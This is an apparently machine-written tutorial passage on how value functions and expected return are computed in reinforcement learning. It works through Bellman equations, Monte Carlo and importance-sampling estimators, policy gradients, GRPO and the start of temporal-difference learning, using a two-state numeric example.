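# Expected Reward in Reinforcement Learning: How Value Functions Are Computed and What Makes Them Hard to Specify

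## Reward, return and expected return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a board game, a chemical plant or the room around a robot, is called the environment. After each action the agent receives a single number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Supervised learning provides the right answer for every training example, but a reinforcement-learning agent receives only a score for what it did, and that score may arrive long after the action that earned it. Researchers have applied the approach to backgammon and Go, to robot control and, more recently, to language models.

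Much of the difficulty comes from delayed rewards. A chess program typically gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end of the game. If it ranked its moves by the reward that immediately follows each one, nearly all of them would tie. To choose well on move ten, it needs a forecast of the reward still to come, which the value function provides. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls.

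### States, actions and returns

The standard model divides time into steps. At step t the agent is in a state s_t, which should contain everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and enters a new state s_{t+1}. (Some textbooks write r_{t+1} for the same reward.) The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, usually written π. A policy may be random, so π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The environment may be random too, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

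The return is the sum of rewards from a given step on:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ...

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the reward is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The designer chooses γ, and how to choose it is disputed.

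In a simple example with two states, A and B, the agent always moves from A to B with reward 0. At B it tries to finish. Half the time it succeeds, and the run ends with reward 10. Otherwise it returns to A with reward 0.

The return from B depends on the run. With probability 1/2, the first attempt succeeds and the return is 10. With probability 1/4, the agent fails once, spends two more steps getting back to B and trying again, and succeeds on the second attempt, so the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With probability 1/8, it fails twice before succeeding and the return is 6.56, and so on. The average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities, is 8.40, though no single run produces that return. This average is the expected return from B, which researchers call the value of B.

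### Value depends on the policy and on the environment

The state-value function V gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy π from there on:

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s, actions chosen by π]

The symbol E stands for the average over everything random, which here means the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The value is defined only for a given policy π, so the strict notation is V^π. "The value of this position" is shorthand for its value to a player who follows a particular policy from there on.

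To illustrate this, suppose the agent has a second action at B. It can either try, as before, or settle, which ends the run immediately with a guaranteed reward of 7. The action-value function Q(s,a) gives the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The values for three policies are as follows.

| What the agent does at B | V(A) | V(B) | Q(B, try) | Q(B, settle) |
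|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 7.56 | 8.40 | 8.40 | 7.00 |
| Tries half the time | 6.77 | 7.52 | 8.05 | 7.00 |
| Always settles | 6.30 | 7.00 | 7.84 | 7.00 |

Settling is worth 7 in every row because it ends the run. Trying has the same odds in every row, but its value ranges from 7.84 to 8.40 because a failed attempt sends the agent back to A and then to B again, where the policy determines what it does next.

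The values depend just as much on the environment. If attempts succeeded 80% of the time instead of half, the values for an agent that always tries would rise to 9.55 at B and 8.59 at A, even though its behaviour had not changed. A correct value estimate can therefore become wrong if either the environment or the agent's policy changes.

The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the agent that tries half the time, trying has an advantage of 8.05 − 7.52, or 0.52 when computed from unrounded values, and settling has an advantage of −0.52. Advantages always average to zero over the policy's own choices. They are useful for learning because they remove the general value of the state and leave only the effect of the chosen action.

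The example also shows that value differs from reward. At B, the expected next reward is 5 for trying and 7 for settling, so an agent that considered only the next reward would settle, even though trying gives B a value 1.40 higher. The reward for leaving A is zero under every policy, but A's value is between 6.30 and 7.56, depending on the policy.

### The Bellman equation

Adding up every possible run by hand worked for B because the runs form a simple series. The general method uses the fact that the return from this step equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

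G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1}

Now take the average of both sides, starting from state s. The left side becomes V(s), by definition. On the right, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the next state is s′, the average of G_{t+1} is V(s′), because the agent goes on with the same policy and the state contains everything relevant about the past. So

V(s) = E[r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s]

In words, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the state that comes next. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. With the probabilities written out it reads

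V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where r(s,a,s′) is the reward for that transition, the outer sum runs over the agent's possible actions and the inner one over the states to which they may lead. The inner sum by itself is Q(s,a), so V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's choices. A state in which the run has ended has value 0.

The derivation assumes that the state contains everything relevant, a requirement researchers call the Markov property. Suppose the exit at B jammed a little more with each failed attempt. The odds of success would then depend on the number of failed attempts as well as the agent's location, so no single number could be the value of B on both the first visit and the tenth. Adding the number of failed attempts to the state solves this problem but creates many more states.

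### Solving it exactly

Return to the example with trying as the only action at B. Anyone who knows the probabilities and the rewards (together, the model of the environment) can write down one equation per state:

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 V(B)

V(B) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 V(A) = 5 + 0.45 V(A)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V(B) = 5 + 0.405 V(B), so V(B) = 5/0.595 = 8.40 and V(A) = 0.9 × 8.40 = 7.56. This agrees with the average over runs, and it took two lines of algebra instead of an infinite series. For a fixed policy the equations are always linear, so n states give n linear equations in n unknowns.

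Another way to solve the equations is to start with any guess, such as zero for both states, substitute it into the right-hand sides, take the results as the new guess, and repeat. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep. This method matters more for what follows because the learning methods work in a similar way.

| Sweep | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
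| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 7.56 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 7.03 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 6.32 | 7.03 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 7.48 | 8.31 | 0.09 |

The first sweep sets B's estimate to 5, the average reward from an attempt, and leaves A's at zero because B's estimate was still zero when the sweep began. The second sweep uses B's 5 to raise A's estimate to 4.5. The third uses A's 4.5 to update B's estimate, which now accounts for the chance of failing and trying again. Each sweep passes information about a reward back by one step, so a reward a hundred steps away takes a hundred sweeps to affect an estimate. (A program that overwrites each estimate immediately, and so uses A's new value when updating B, needs half as many sweeps here.) Methods that compute values or good policies from a model in this way are called dynamic programming.

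### Why the sweeps converge

If two sets of estimates differ by at most d at every state, then after one sweep on each they differ by at most γd at every state. The sweep uses the same expected reward for both sets at each state, so the rewards cancel when one new estimate is subtracted from the other. This leaves γ times an average of the gaps at the next states, and that average cannot exceed d, because no gap does.

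If one of the two sets is the true values, a sweep leaves it unchanged, because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation. If the other set is the current estimates, each sweep multiplies their largest error by γ or less. After k sweeps, the largest error is at most γ^k times its initial size, so it goes to zero from any starting guess when γ is below 1. The Bellman equation then has only one solution, because a sweep would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving both unchanged.

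Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives the proof for both finite and infinite sets of states and derives both conclusions from the Banach fixed point theorem. By this theorem, an operation that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeating the operation converges to that point.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the example, the error is multiplied by 0.9 and 0.45 alternately, because half of all attempts at B end the run, leaving no later estimate to add error. The worst case still gives a fair idea of how the work grows as later rewards count for more. Guaranteeing a tenfold cut in the error takes 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

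At γ = 1 the guarantee no longer holds. The example would still work, because every run eventually ends, and both states would be worth 10. But if attempts at B always failed, the equations would become V(A) = V(B) and V(B) = V(A). Any value shared by both states satisfies them, and the sweeps never correct wrong starting values. With γ = 0.9, the same loop has only one solution, zero for both states.

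### From values to better policies

So far the policy was fixed. To look for the best one, replace the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Value iteration sweeps through the states repeatedly with this rule. In the example, the agent can again settle for 7, and both estimates start at zero. On the first sweep, B gets 7, because settling brings 7 and trying brings only 5 while A's estimate is zero. On the second, A rises to 6.3. On the third, trying at B is worth 5 + 0.45 × 6.3 = 7.84, which is more than 7, so trying becomes the preferred action. It remains so as the estimates climb to the values found earlier, 7.56 for A and 8.40 for B.

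The convergence argument still holds, although the maximum makes the equations nonlinear. It needs one additional lemma, which Ye proves, that the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. Once the values have converged, the agent can take the action with the highest Q in each state. Ye shows that this greedy policy is optimal, provided that every state has a best action, which is always true when the number of actions is finite.

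In another method, policy iteration, the agent computes the values of its current policy, switches to whichever action looks best by those values, and repeats. If it starts with the policy of always settling, B is worth 7 and A is worth 6.3. Trying in B is then worth 7.84, so the agent switches to trying. Under the new policy's values, trying is worth 8.40 and settling is still worth 7, so the agent makes no more changes. These switches can't make a policy worse in any state, and there are finitely many policies, so the process must stop.

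### When nobody can do the sums

All of this requires a model and enough computing power to sweep through its states. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, so one sweep at a million updates per second would take about three million years. Other problems grow just as quickly, because each feature used to describe a situation multiplies the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

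Many tasks have no model. Nobody has a table of the probabilities that a robot's gripper will slip or a customer will cancel an order. Even when the rules are public, as in a card game, calculating the probability of every next situation can take far more work than dealing the cards and observing what happens.

The agent can instead estimate values from samples, meaning runs it has experienced or simulated. It can average complete returns or apply the Bellman equation to the transitions it observes. In a large environment it cannot store a separate value for each state, so designers use a function with adjustable parameters, today usually a neural network, which also estimates values for states the agent has never visited. Researchers call a learned value function a critic when they use it to train a policy. Training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted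 and less likely if it was worse.

Estimates are subject to two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, the difference between the true value and the estimate's average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Variance is the scatter of the estimate around that average from one repetition to the next.

When trying is the only action, V(B) = 8.40. The return from a single run starting at B is an unbiased estimate of this value, but it has a variance of 3.79, since the return is 10 half the time and otherwise 8.1, 6.56 or less. Starting the sweeps from zero and stopping after the third gives 7.03 every time, so that estimate has no variance but a bias of −1.38. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which makes the unfinished sweeps better than the single run, at 1.90 against 3.79. Averaging two runs halves their variance to 1.90, which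 equals the error of the sweeps, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.04, while the error of the sweeps stays the same. Which kind of error to accept therefore depends on how much data there is. The sweeps also need the model, so this comparison is only an illustration.

Learning is on-policy when the runs come from the policy whose value one wants, and off-policy when they come from another. Off-policy data are attractive because old runs and records of human experts are easy to reuse, but an estimator has to correct for the difference between the two policies. Suppose one wants the value of always trying, and the records come from an agent that settled half the time. As more of these records are collected, their average return from B approaches 7.52 instead of the correct 8.40. If the recorded agent always settled, no correction can help, because the records contain no attempts.

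## Estimating value from complete outcomes

The value of a state is an average of returns, so the most direct way to estimate it is to observe some returns and average them. Researchers call the result a Monte Carlo estimate. To collect these returns, the agent follows its policy until the run, or episode, ends, then adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state it visited.

In the example with states A and B, an agent that always tries gets a return from A of 9 with probability 1/2, 7.29 with probability 1/4, 5.90 with probability 1/8, and so on. The mean of these returns is 7.56, which matches the value from the Bellman equation, and their standard deviation is about 1.75. If the agent averages its returns from A over many episodes, the average will approach 7.56, even if the agent doesn't know the probability of success at B.

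### Averaging returns

A run may pass through the same state several times. If the agent fails once at B and then succeeds, it visits A twice, with a return of 7.29 from the first visit and 9 from the second. First-visit averaging counts only the 7.29, while every-visit averaging counts both.

Sutton and Barto (2018) explain why the first-visit average is unbiased in *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. Each run contributes one return, and the returns are independent draws from the same distribution, whose mean is the value by definition. The standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. For state A, it is 0.18 after a hundred runs and 0.018 after ten thousand.

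Every-visit averaging is biased when there are few runs. The last visit to A in every run leads straight to success and a return of 9, however many attempts the run takes, and these late returns pull the average up. After a single run, the every-visit estimate of V(A) is 8.24 on average, which is 0.68 too high. The bias shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. Sutton and Barto note that practitioners often prefer every-visit methods anyway, because the program does not have to track which states it has already visited.

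Nor does the program have to store old returns. When the N-th return for a state arrives, it can update the estimate directly:

V(s) ← V(s) + (1/N) [G_t − V(s)]

Suppose the first three returns from A are 9, 5.90 and 9. The estimate starts at 9, moves halfway towards 5.90, which gives 7.45, and then moves a third of the way towards 9, which gives 7.97, the average of the three returns. If the policy keeps changing, old returns come from behaviour the agent has abandoned, so designers replace 1/N with a small constant such as 0.05 to make recent returns count for more than old ones.

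### The case for using only observed returns

The target in this update, the number towards which the estimate moves, consists entirely of rewards the agent received. It uses none of the agent's own estimates, so a wrong estimate for B has no effect on the estimate for A. In dynamic programming, errors can spread from one state to another because each sweep updates estimates using other estimates.

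Independent estimates also save work, because the computation needed to evaluate one state does not depend on how many others there are. For example, a program can evaluate a single backgammon position by playing many games from it and averaging the results. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) notes that this technique had produced superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but only weak amateur play in Go.

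Sutton and Barto applied the method to blackjack, with 200 states that depend on the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11. After 10,000 simulated games, the averages were still rough, especially for hands with a usable ace, which come up less often. After 500,000 games, they approximated the value function very well.

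Another advantage is that the averages do not depend on the Markov property. Suppose the exit at B works half the time on the first attempt and a quarter of the time on later ones, and the agent cannot tell the attempts apart. The first-visit average still converges to 7.58, the correct expected return for an agent arriving at B for the first time. The every-visit average converges to 6.77, a blend of 7.58 for first arrivals and 6.37 for later ones. This is the correct average over all arrivals, but it is not the expected return for either kind, because averaging cannot recover information that the state leaves out. Sutton and Barto claim only that Monte Carlo methods "may be less harmed" when the property fails.

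### The costs of complete returns

A complete return includes random variation from every later step. A Go player may make an excellent move but lose the game through a blunder sixty moves later, and the return for the excellent move is then −1. If each of a hundred steps adds independent noise with a variance of 1, the undiscounted return has a variance of 100, even when we are evaluating only the first action. This noise shrinks slowly as more returns are averaged.

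The agent must also wait until an episode ends before learning from it. A chemical plant may run for months, and some tasks never end. Designers can cut the return off after a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.9, a cut after a hundred steps loses almost nothing, because later rewards have weights below 0.00003. With γ = 0.999, the weight at that point is still 0.90.

To improve its policy, an agent without a model needs the value of each action, but it can only average returns for actions it takes. One remedy is to start episodes from randomly chosen pairs of states and actions. This is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere, so designers more often make the policy choose a random action a small fraction of the time. The agent then learns the values of a policy that still takes random actions, which are lower than those of the best policy.

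### Correcting for data from another policy

Importance sampling is the standard correction for off-policy data. It weights each return by how much more likely its actions were under the policy of interest, π, than under the recorded policy, b:

w = [π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t)] × [π(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) / b(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})] × ...

The product runs to the end of the episode. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the correction can be computed without a model of the environment.

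In the earlier case, records from an agent that settled half the time are used to estimate the value of always trying. Each attempt contributes a factor of 1/0.5 = 2, and settling contributes a factor of zero. A run that succeeds on its third attempt therefore gets a weight of 8, and two thirds of the runs get a weight of zero. The weighted returns from B average 8.40, which is the correct value, but their variance is 220, compared with 3.79 for runs of the right policy. The same accuracy therefore takes about 58 times as many runs.

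Without discounting, the variance would be infinite. Each additional attempt makes a run four times rarer in the records and multiplies its squared weight by four, so runs of every length contribute equally to an infinite sum. Sutton and Barto simulated a similar loop whose correct value was 1. In ten separate simulations, the estimates had not settled on 1 after millions of episodes.

Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. This introduces a bias. With a single run, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the observed return, whichever policy produced it. But the bias shrinks with more data, and no single return can have a weight greater than one in the average. In the undiscounted loop at B, every run with a nonzero weight has a return of 10, so the estimate is correct from the first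 such run. Sutton and Barto say the weighted version usually has far lower variance in practice, and they strongly prefer it.

Another improvement, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward using only the factors for actions up to that point. An action cannot affect an earlier reward, so its factor would add only noise to that reward's weight. Leaving out the later factors keeps the average unchanged and can reduce the variance.

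### Learning from outcomes with a neural network

In Go, the agent almost never encounters the same position twice, so there are rarely several returns to average for one position. Designers instead train a network to predict the observed return from the state by minimising the squared error. The constant that minimises the expected squared distance to a random number is its mean, so a network that minimises this error over enough data will output the expected return, even though it is trained only on individual returns.

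AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion five games to none, used a value network of this kind. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to imitate human moves, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then trained the value network to predict the winner of games that the improved policy played against itself. The return was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Training applied a form of the incremental rule to the value network's parameters, changing them in proportion to the outcome minus the prediction.

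Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete games from an online Go server. This failed because the network learned to recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen. (Always predicting a draw would give an error of 1.) Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so a game of 200 moves supplies 200 training examples but only one independent result.

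The team solved this problem by using only one position per game. They generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the errors became 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set. Self-play also replaced human games, so the new sampling may not account for all of the fall from 0.37 to 0.234. The gap between training and test error nearly disappeared, which is better evidence that the new sampling stopped the memorisation. The method needed so many games that only a simulator could supply them.

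Once the network was trained, a single evaluation was almost as accurate as averaging the results of games played out by the strong policy, and it used 1/15,000 of the computation. AlphaGo played best when it gave equal weight to the network's prediction and the result of a new game played out quickly by a weaker policy. Both estimates relied on complete outcomes, since the network had learned from the results of millions of past games.

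A more recent example is $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a robot system from Physical Intelligence. It controls robots with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a separate value network on the observed returns of complete episodes. The value represents the number of steps left until success, rescaled to lie between −1 and 0. The network assigns probabilities to 201 ranges of return, and the average over those ranges serves as the value.

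Amin and colleagues call this a Monte Carlo estimator and concede that it is "less optimal than a more classic off-policy Q-function estimator", but they chose it because they found it simple and highly reliable. It also has the off-policy problem. At first the data are human demonstrations, so the network predicts how well the demonstrators would do from a given situation. As the robot adds its own attempts, the prediction shifts towards the performance of a mixture of the demonstrators and the robot, which is not the value of the robot's current policy.

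The system trains its value network on observed returns, but its advantages include an estimate of future rewards. To calculate an action's advantage, it adds the rewards over the next several steps to the value network's estimate for the state reached, then subtracts the estimate for the starting state. The robot's policy then learns from all the data, with an extra input that marks whether each action's advantage was good.

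On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These results show that a value network trained on outcomes is good enough for demanding physical work, but they do not isolate the effect of the Monte Carlo targets because they come from the whole method, including human corrections.

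### Policy gradients without a value function

The agent can also use complete returns to improve its policy directly, without estimating values at all. Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, and J(θ) is the expected return of a whole run. To keep the formulas short, let γ = 1. Write τ for a run, p(τ) for its probability and R(τ) for its return. Then J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all runs, and only p(τ) depends on θ. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

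∇J(θ) = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = Σ_τ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The last expression is an average over runs, so the agent can estimate it by sampling. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero and the agent does not need to know them. What remains is a sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over the steps. Rewards received before step t do not depend on the action taken then, and their contribution averages to zero. This leaves

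∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ]

In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, the agent changes its parameters after each run to make each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. This estimate of the gradient is unbiased but noisy. If all returns are positive, even bad actions become more likely when the agent takes them, and their probability falls over time only because better actions receive larger increases.

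Subtracting a baseline b(s_t) from the return reduces this noise. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action. Its average contribution in a state is

Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

because the action probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. So the baseline changes the scatter of the gradient estimate and leaves its average alone.

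Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with fixed rewards of 10 and 7. A logistic function of one parameter, currently zero, determines the choice, so each action has probability 1/2. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a sample of the gradient is either 0.5 × 10 = 5 or −0.5 × 7 = −3.5, and the average is 0.75. With the expected reward, 8.5, as the baseline, the samples are 0.5 × 1.5 and −0.5 × −1.5. Both equal 0.75, so the variance in this example is zero.

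The natural baseline is V(s), which makes the weight G_t − V(s_t) a noisy sample of the advantage. Many systems train a critic to estimate V(s). If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors make learning less efficient but do not bias the gradient, because subtracting any function of the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A designer who can get a reasonable baseline with fewer resources has little reason to train a critic just for this.

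### Comparing answers within a group

Designers can compute such a baseline for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a typical mathematics task, the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. The model can generate as many answers to the same prompt as the computing budget allows, and their average reward can serve as the baseline.

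Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a method built on this idea in 2024 under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give its formula. For an answer with reward r_i, the advantage is

Â_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO takes its update rule from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that usually trains a critic. The rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once the change exceeds a set limit.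 A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference model.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is also the same from every token, so REINFORCE would weight them equally too. But GRPO lacks a baseline that changes as the answer develops. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right until a mistake at token 300 reduces the chance to 5%. A perfect critic would assign an advantage of −0.55 to token 300. If the answer turns out wrong, GRPO reduces the probability of all its tokens, including the 299 sound ones before the mistake. Similar sound steps also occur in right answers, so these errors tend to cancel, but only over many samples.

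GRPO has no value model, but it still uses a value estimate. The policy generates all eight answers from the same state, so their average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of V at the prompt. This estimate is noisy. If the true success rate is 25%, the average of eight rewards has a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimate applies only to the prompt, and GRPO discards it after the update.

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged requires that the baseline not depend on the action. The group mean does depend on it, because it includes the reward of the answer being judged, but this only shrinks the gradient by an eighth. The difference between r_i and the mean of all eight rewards is 7/8 of the difference between r_i and the mean of the other seven. For a right answer in the example, that is 7/8 × (1 − 1/7) = 0.75, as before. The mean of the other seven is a valid baseline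 because those answers are independent of this one.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight prompts get relative to each other, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. It is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right and 0.33 when one is, so dividing raises the second prompt's weight relative to the first by a factor of about 1.5. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers. A wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.00058, so training does less to discourage wrong answers when they are long.

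*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". In the example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, and a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its answer. The method is then REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, apart from a constant factor and the limits on each update. Liu and colleagues reported that the change shortened answers, particularly wrong ones, without lowering accuracy.

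Neither version learns anything from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is then zero. At a success rate of 25%, all eight answers are wrong 10% of the time. At 1%, this happens 92% of the time, so most of the computation on such a prompt is wasted.

### DeepSeek's reasons for having no value model

DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025), a reasoning model trained with GRPO, gives two main reasons for leaving out the value model. The first is that a value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed for training. The second is that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer. R1 often revises earlier steps in its long chains of reasoning, so a mistake halfway through may not affect the final answer.

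Using the group mean instead of a critic saves computation, although sampling many answers per prompt also takes computation. It is less clear that critics should be dropped because values are hard to predict. A value function estimates how often answers that begin a certain way succeed, not whether a particular answer will. If the beginning of an answer contains almost no information about its outcome, the correct value stays near the prompt's average, and the group mean loses little by ignoring the text. If the beginning is informative but current networks cannot extract the information, a better critic would help. We can't tell which is the case just from the fact that models revise their reasoning.

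Group averaging also needs many attempts from the same starting point. This is trivial for a mathematics prompt and easy in most simulators, but a robot in someone's kitchen cannot return the room to exactly the same state before each attempt. Asadulaev and colleagues cite work by de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) which suggests that group baselines generally cannot replace a critic in classical reinforcement-learning environments.

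### Signs of value inside critic-free models

Asadulaev and colleagues ask why training without a critic works as well as it does on long answers, and propose that value information is present in another form. Their claim is about the value gradient, the derivative of V with respect to the state, which measures how a small change in the state would affect the expected return. In a language model, the state can be a vector of the network's internal activations, which can vary by small amounts.

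The exact part of the argument assumes that every step of a run is differentiable and that all randomness comes from noise unaffected by the state or the parameters. One can then differentiate a single sampled return with respect to an earlier state and call the result λ_t. Averaging λ_t over the noise gives the derivative of the average return, which is the value gradient:

E[ λ_t | s_t = s ] = ∂V(s)/∂s

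Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes λ_t backwards from the end of the run. At each step, it adds the state's effect on the current reward to γ times its effect on later rewards through the next state. Differentiating G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1} with respect to the state gives the same rule. In this idealised setting, backpropagation therefore produces a Monte Carlo sample of the value gradient without a critic.

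Real language models violate the assumption because choosing a token is a discrete step that cannot be differentiated. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that much of the signal still passes through attention, which lets a transformer use activations from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. By their bound, the lost part of the signal grows with the square root of the policy's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. Language models are nearly certain of most tokens, so little of the signal should usually be lost. The most should be lost where the model is undecided, and those may be the tokens whose choice most affects the rest of the answer.

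The step from the idealised setting to transformers has other weak points. The backward recursion follows from the chain rule, and any training loss summed over tokens has a similar one, including the loss for ordinary next-word prediction, so the recursion's form alone is not evidence of value information. The paper also defines its signal at the final layer. In the paper's description of a transformer, each layer takes its input from the layer below, so the final-layer activations at one token do not feed into later tokens. The argument would have to apply to lower layers for credit to pass backwards through attention.

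The experiments test the prediction that the gain from reinforcement learning equals the usable value-gradient signal multiplied by the "headroom", a measure of how much reward the model could gain by favouring answers it already produces. Headroom is small when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. With the paper's formula at its simplest setting (α = 1) and rewards of 0 or 1, headroom is 0.120 at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.007 at 1% and 0.004 at 99%.

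Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, and trained each with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the right label. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gain was about 0.60. A predictor that also included the model's reward before training had a correlation of about 0.73 with the model's reward after training.

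These correlations are suggestive at most. The checkpoints come from a single training run, and reward before training unsurprisingly helps to predict reward after it. Asadulaev and colleagues describe the set-up as "controlled and partially toy-like", since they chose a differentiable reward so they could compute the value gradient exactly. The answer is also only one label, so the task hardly tests whether credit propagates back through a long chain of reasoning, the puzzle that motivated the hypothesis.

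In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan and colleagues (2024) looked for value-like quantities in a language model's activations. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement-learning tasks as text, and its choices improved as more rewards appeared in the prompt. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into separate features, they found features that tracked action values and temporal-difference errors, the gaps between one-step targets and current estimates. Changing those features altered the model's behaviour and its internal value estimates, which is stronger evidence than correlation alone.

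That experiment left the model's parameters fixed, so the learning took place within the prompt. It shows that a network trained to predict text can represent expected reward when a task requires it. The experiment did not address whether GRPO uses such features when it changes a model's parameters.

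## Estimating value from later estimates

A Monte Carlo learner updates its estimates only when the run ends, although evidence about the outcome usually arrives earlier. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who on Monday predicts a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. A Monte Carlo learner waits until Saturday and compares both forecasts with the weather. Sutton's method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because Tuesday's forecast uses more information.

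Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the current estimate for a later state as part of the training target for an earlier one, which is a form of bootstrapping. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards that of the next in 1959, and Sutton later provided the first formal results on why such methods work.

### The one-step update

By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the average of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) over everything that can follow state s. Dynamic programming computes this average from a model. An agent without a model can take one step and use the reward and next state it observes as a single sample. It does not know the true value of the next state, so it substitutes its current estimate, then moves V(s_t) part of the way towards the result:

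V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, δ_t, which is positive when the step went better than the estimate for s_t implied. This method is called TD(0). The Monte Carlo update is the same except that it uses G_t in place of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}).

In the example where the agent always tries at B and γ = 0.9, let α be 0.5 and let both estimates start at zero. Suppose that in each of the first two runs the agent goes from A to B, succeeds on its first try, and receives a reward of 10.

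| After run | V(A), TD | V(B), TD | V(A), Monte Carlo | V(B), Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 7.5 |

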